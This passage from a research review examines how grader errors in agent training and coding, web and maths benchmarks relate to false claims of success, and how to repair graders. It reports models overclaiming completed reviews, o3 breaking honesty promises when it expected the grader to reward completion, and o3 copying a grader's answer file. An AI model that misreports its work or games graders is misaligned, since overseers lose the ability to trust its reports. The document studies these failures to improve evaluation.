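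Rewards for true claims also contributed. At a ratio of 1.25, honest bug reports should have prevailed, but they first fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the correct functions in the training set. The model was rewarded for calling these functions "correct", which made it more likely to call buggy functions correct too. In a single run without the correct functions, the model reported 92% of bugs after ten steps, compared with 26% when they were included. But by step 30, the model trained without them called every correct function buggy.

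Agents could learn to claim success falsely even under a perfect grader. When a successful run ends with "all done", the reward reinforces that message as well as the work, and the habit could carry over to runs that fail. Smyth and colleagues similarly suggest that if agents in training always did the work they reported, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. An agent could then learn to claim completion but start overclaiming only later, on tasks that are more tedious to finish.

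Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model on logic puzzles, in which it had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. Before this training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to distinguish puzzles where the statement followed from puzzles where it didn't. After training, the model answered "derivable" almost every time, but the classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle well, so training had changed the model's answers without erasing the information needed to get them right.

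The experiment shows that GRPO can teach a model to make false claims when those claims earn the reward. But the claim was the model's whole answer, while an agent's report is one message at the end of many actions. If tests alone decide the reward, the report doesn't affect it.

An agent might still write for the grader if it expects the grader to read the message. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped these preferences.

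The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made honesty depend more on what the model expected the grader to reward. The study measured beliefs about graders, not the effect of grader errors, so it doesn't show that false positives caused the change.

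### What OpenAI said about o3

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blames o3's false accounts of its work on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. The passage they cite, from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), makes a weaker claim. It lists several possible sources of deception, including deceptive text in the pretraining data. Another is reinforcement learning, where models "may learn to be overconfident, cheat, or 'trick' fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward.

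OpenAI then gives o3 as an example of the behaviour. The model sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or invented prior experiences. OpenAI doesn't say in this passage how much of this came from faulty graders, and it reports no experiment in which it changed o3's graders. The passage is a developer's informed account of how such behaviour can arise, but it doesn't establish what caused it in o3.

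OpenAI did report the effect of rewarding honesty. It gave gpt-5-thinking, o3's successor, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks were too large, for example, and some browsing tasks had broken tools.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
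| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

The two models differ in other ways, so the new rewards may not account for the whole drop. Even if they do, the drop doesn't show why o3 made false claims, because rewarding admissions should reduce such claims whatever their cause.

The improvement also may not extend to other kinds of tasks. OpenAI had rewarded admissions on tasks that the model could not fully complete. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete file reviews, which were tedious but possible to finish.

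### Other explanations for overclaiming

Models may learn to claim success by imitating the reports in their training data. People who write that they have finished a job usually have, so the data contains many confident reports and few admissions that the work is incomplete. Model-written examples could strengthen this habit. If developers keep only the runs that passed, most examples will end with a claim of success even if the grader never made a mistake.

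Imitation of human writing explains some of o3's false claims, such as its invented past experiences, better than rewards do. People often refer to past experiences when they write, but inventing an experience would not help a program pass its tests.

Another possible cause is preference training, in which people or models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Smyth and colleagues cite research that found assertive answers can seem more factual than they are, and that preference training can make models more convincing without an equal gain in correctness. A rater who prefers a confident report to an honest one makes much the same mistake as a judge that relies on the agent's report. But the rater's mistake occurs at a different stage of training, so correcting the tests for agent tasks would not remove it.

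Agents may also make false claims because they lose track of what they have done. The record of a long run can be hard for the model to use even when it fits in the context window. This could explain a false claim by an agent that read 95 of 100 files and forgot the other five, but it is less convincing for the many false claims by agents that had read less than a tenth of the material.

Losing track of the work may matter more when an agent hands some of it to other agents, called subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest. Using subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Among incomplete reviews, the share containing an explicit false claim fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but the share that either made a false claim or didn't mention the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.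 The coordinating agent may not have known which files its subagents had skipped.

An agent can also report a check it didn't make, even on a short task. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the version in the file.

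These causes can also act together. Imitation could supply the habit of claiming success, for example, and a lenient judge could then reward it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The clearest test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, giving some a weak grader and others a corrected one. Zhang's experiment with weak and strong tests used this design, but it covered short programs and measured only whether they worked.

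A version for agents needs four graders, because tests and judges should have different effects:

- tests that accept some unfinished work;
- the same tests with the missing checks added;
- a judge that sees only the final message;
- the same judge with the log and final files as well.

All four should grade the same tasks, with the same number of runs and training steps. The weak tests and the weak judge should accept unfinished work about equally often at the start. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from their error rates rather than from whether they use the message.

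The main outcome should be how accurately the agent reports its work on new tasks after training. The training rewards can't measure this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the errors a grader accepts, so researchers need separate checks. For agents, a program could list what each run completed, and people could compare that list with the agent's final message.

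An agent trained with the corrected grader might make fewer false claims because it reports its work more accurately, or because it finishes more tasks and so has fewer opportunities to overclaim. A simple count of false claims can't separate these effects. The researchers should therefore also record a set of unfinished runs, stop each one just before its final message, and have every trained model write that message. Since the work is identical, any difference in false claims must come from how the models report it.

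Tests for false claims of success should also include runs in which the model completed the task, because a model that always admits failure would make no false claims. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this kind of overcorrection when they rewarded bug reports too heavily, and their two coding models ended up calling about half of the correct functions buggy.

The explanations predict different results on the recorded unfinished runs:

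| Explanation | Expected pattern of false claims |
|---|---|
| The grader rewards the claim | more after training with the weak judge than with the corrected one, and little difference between the two sets of tests |
| Rewards for true claims carry over | an increase under all four graders |
| Imitation | common before reinforcement learning, and similar under all four graders |
| Preference training | more common if the starting model has been through this stage |
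| Loss of track | fewer when the model receives a list of what remains undone |

If weak tests only encourage agents to stop early, models trained with them will leave more new tasks unfinished but won't make more false claims about the recorded runs. If these models do make more false claims, then false positives affect reporting even when the grader ignores the message, and the simple argument is more accurate than the reward table suggests.

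An 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-claim rates of 50% and 60% requires about 390 independent messages per grader. The number of training runs also matters, because runs with identical settings can produce different results. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle settings, one of two training runs ended with at least 60% honest answers and the other did not. With only one run per grader, a researcher could mistake such variation for an effect of the grader.

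Agents may claim a full review because they lose track of which files they have read. Researchers can test this explanation without training a model by giving existing models a list of the unread files just before the final message and counting how many still claim a full review.

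## Correcting a grader without rejecting correct work

A grader that failed every run would never produce a false positive, so anyone who repairs a grader has to count both kinds of error. Suppose an agent must write a program that reads a file of sales and produces a report with each region's total. The original test checks only that the report exists and names every region. An auditor collects 20 wrong programs and 20 correct ones, then tightens the test in three steps:

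| Test | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the report names every region | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Step 1: also check each total | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Step 2: also try a second sales file, which includes refunds | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Step 3: also require the reference program's exact output | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.60 |

Checking the totals catches eight programs that add up the sales incorrectly. The second file catches nine more: six that have the first file's totals typed in and three that ignore refunds. The last wrong program lists one region twice. Requiring the exact output catches it, but also rejects five correct programs that list the regions in a different order and three that write "1200" instead of "1200.00". The task didn't specify the order or the number format.

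An agent that succeeded on 60% of its runs and wrote programs like these would score 62% after step 2 and 36% after step 3. The auditor could have replaced step 3 with a check that each region appears only once, which would have caught the last wrong program without rejecting any correct ones.

Developers get conflicting advice on which error to minimise. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritising precision, the share of passes that are correct, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. On these 40 programs, step 3 has higher precision than step 2 (100% against 95%) but a lower J.

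### How often graders reject correct work

Rajan cites two OpenAI audits that found widespread faults in programming benchmarks. The first, from February 2026, examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% doesn't apply to typical tasks, because the audit chose tasks that models often failed, and tests that reject correct work make failure more common.

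The second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. That figure includes tasks with faults other than rejecting correct work. The benchmark's maintainers repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for version 2.

Web and desktop benchmarks have similar problems. The 15.3% of fail verdicts that Dong and colleagues found to be wrong had two causes:

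| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Grader rejected correct work | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The two causes need different repairs. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly identified which five of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book, but the grader failed it. A better answer check would fix that. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information, so no change to the grader could make the task possible. The AssistantBench failures came from search engines that had stopped working and from pages that required the agent to prove it was human.

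Graders of mathematical answers also reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. These were rejected mostly because the grader couldn't handle their language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

Scientific graders often have tolerances that are too tight. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of research tasks that physicists based on their own projects. Before accepting a task, reviewers examined at least three trial runs by leading agents for signs that the grader had passed incorrect work or failed correct work. A common problem was an unjustified numerical tolerance that failed agents using a correct physical model.

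These findings don't show that graders are more often too strict than too lenient. Dong and colleagues examined only work that had been graded as failing, so they could not have found a false positive, and OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that models often failed. Liu and colleagues logged 24 defects that made graders reject correct work and two that made them accept wrong work, but that count may have the same bias.

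The choice of runs also biases the repair. An auditor who reads only failed runs will find reasons to loosen the grader but none to tighten it, so the repaired grader may accept more wrong work than before. Reading only passed runs may instead lead the auditor to make the grader reject more correct work.

### What repairs have achieved

CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had a check that looked for a particular word in a log. This is weak evidence of a successful attack, because an agent might put the word there without the attack working. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to the benchmark while it was in development. They report that the resulting changes reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and that cybersecurity experts confirmed this. The figure covers only false positives, so it doesn't show whether the new checks reject any attacks that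 worked.

Repairing a few graders can remove a large share of the false positives. In Zhang's experiment, 18 MBPP exercises accounted for about half of the false positives but made up 7% of the training set. The effect of repairing them is estimated from the existing runs, since nobody trained a model with only those 18 repaired.

Replacing the original tests with the stronger ones would have been a poor repair. The stronger tests reject some correct programs, as Zhang's audit showed, and they don't include the originals. On 313 of 378 MBPP exercises, the two sets share no tests, so a program could pass all the new tests and still fail an old one. Zhang swapped the sets to compare their effects on training, but someone repairing a grader would normally keep the sound original tests and add to them.

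Restricting what agents can access also helps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. One task required the agent to find certain IDs in a 50 MB log. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers.

Thaman then restricted access to such files, varied the intermediate results, verified each step and protected the grading code. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share that completed the task barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. With the answer file hidden, o3 completed the log task without a shortcut.

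A separate program recalculated the answers outside the agent's environment, so a run could take a shortcut and still be correct, as o3's did. The 6.5% baseline is therefore not a false-positive rate. It is also hard to reproduce from the rest of the paper. The 13 models' published rates average about 4.6% on standard tasks and 9.2% on harder versions, and the baseline may combine the two. The steady completion rate suggests that the restrictions blocked little honest work.

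Language models can write new tests quickly, but many are faulty. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches and ran them on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. The faults Rajan examined were ordinary mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of what the documentation says. If such a test were added to a benchmark, any agent that solved the task correctly would fail it.

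Discarding tests that reject the reference patch is not enough, because a test that accepts it may also accept the wrong patch. In one round of repairs, a model-based judge rated seven of eight weak tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier count of nine repaired tasks out of 11, but Rajan has since corrected that count because it relied on the judge.

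Rajan's later repairs, each confirmed by running the new test, were more successful. Of 324 wrong patches in the data used to train one coding agent, 290 now have a test that rejects them and accepts the reference patch. These tests may still reject other correct patches. Rajan cites another study in which only 9.21% of model-written test sets both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

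### Combining two graders

Adding a second grader changes both error rates, in directions that depend on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose two graders each pass 10% of bad work and reject 5% of good work, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either grader alone | 10% | 5% |
| Pass only if both pass | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
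| Pass if either passes | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

*FrontierPhysics* requires an agent to pass numerical tests and satisfy a model-based judge on every essential criterion. This suits a benchmark that should accept only publishable research, but it means either grader might wrongly reject correct work.

TinyV, a small model that Gupta and Joshi describe, uses the opposite rule for mathematical answers. It rechecks only the answers that a strict program has rejected, and accepts those it classifies as correct. Training with it improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. But its creators didn't report how often it accepts wrong answers, and each one it accepts is a false positive that the strict program would have avoided.

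Real graders rarely make independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model-based judges made the same mistakes so often that they were worth about two independent votes. Two judges that miss the same kind of error will both pass the same wrong run, so requiring both to pass it would lower the false-positive rate by much less than the table suggests. Pairing tests with a judge that looks at different evidence works better.

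### A repair procedure

1. **Reproduce the error.** Save the exact run or output that the grader misjudged, and confirm that the current version of the grader still misjudges it. Rajan's repair program looked up wrong patches by their position in a results file, but a later experiment had replaced the file. As a result, 19 of the 20 patches it tried to block weren't the ones that Rajan had confirmed.

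2. **Add the smallest check that catches the error.** The check should test something the task requires. If the instructions are unclear, the benchmark's designers have to clarify them before the grader can enforce them. Some limits also need an expert. Rajan left the scientific grader that accepted a rescaled map unrepaired, because someone with knowledge of the field has to decide how much error is acceptable.

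3. **Run the reference solution and several correct alternatives.** The alternatives should come from different people or models and solve the task in different ways. A grader that accepts only the reference may be checking its incidental details, as *SWE-ABS* found in the new tests for 53 tasks. The reference can also be worse than the alternative. In 15 training examples that Rajan reviewed, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did.

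4. **Rerun the wrong candidates.** This includes the run that started the repair, older wrong runs and near-misses like those in *Veritas*. Each should fail because of the missing or incorrect work, not because the new test crashed. The auditor should then search for new errors, since a repair may block only the known ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges from *AdvJudge-Zero* 8.75% to 31% of the time.

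5. **Re-score old runs.** If the instructions haven't changed, the auditor can apply the new grader to saved outputs. Liu and colleagues run the agents again if a repair adds information to the instructions. In the sales example, an instruction to list regions alphabetically would make it unfair to re-score programs written before it existed.

Liu and colleagues recommend two further checks that help find graders that are too strict. One is to carry out the method the instructions prescribe and see whether it can reach the required accuracy. If it can't, an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

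An auditor can also compare solutions that different agents wrote independently. If several agents give the same answer and the grader rejects it every time, the reference may be wrong. Three versions of GPT-5.6 failed a task to build a circuit simulator, but mostly on different circuits. They had only two failed circuits in common, so an auditor could start with those.

If several agents give the same answer and the grader rejects it, the grader may be wrong, but the auditor still has to check the answer against the instructions. Zhang found that models from five separate training runs could share the same mistaken convention, which made their failures look like a fault in the tests.

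If re-scoring changes verdicts, the auditor should report how many passes became fails and how many fails became passes, because the two can cancel out in the overall score.

### What to publish with a score

Readers need to know how often the grader made each kind of error on the agent whose score they are reading. For an agent in training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on its own outputs at the start and end. A developer who labelled one run on each of 400 tasks at both points might publish this:

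| Item | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 48.5% | 58.3% |
| Unsuccessful runs passed | 4 of 200 (2%, interval 0.8–5.0%) | 22 of 180 (12%, interval 8–18%) |
| Successful runs rejected | 10 of 200 (5%, interval 3–9%) | 9 of 220 (4%, interval 2–8%) |
| Tasks passed by a do-nothing agent | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Tasks passed by the best guessing strategy | 6 of 400 | 6 of 400 |
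| Grader version | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The reported success rate rose by almost 10 percentage points, but the true rate rose by only 5, from 50% to 55%. Most of the difference came from the higher false-positive rate, although nobody had changed the grader. Someone who measured the error rates only at the start would have concluded that the grader slightly understated the agent's performance.

The developer should also publish:

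- how people or stronger tests decided which runs really succeeded, and how many cases they left unclear;
- the exact grader, including any judge's model, prompt and settings;
- known faults, with a note on whether each one passes wrong work or rejects correct work;
- the individual verdicts and the saved outputs, so that others can grade them again.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend naming the grader used for the final evaluation separately from the one used in training, and reporting a more trustworthy measure of success alongside the training reward. If the reward keeps rising after that measure levels off, the agent may be exploiting the grader.

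Developers may repair a grader before a training run ends. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of groups of agents, reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single run. Some environments exposed answers or the names of hidden tests, and one collection lacked reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. After such a fix, the average reward could change because of the grader instead of the agents, so the developer should record which grader version scored each attempt.

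A known fault should stay on the list until someone has tested its repair. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems that its maintainers had found in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0. But according to Rajan, it fixed none of the faults behind the four wrong passes he confirmed among public results for version 2.
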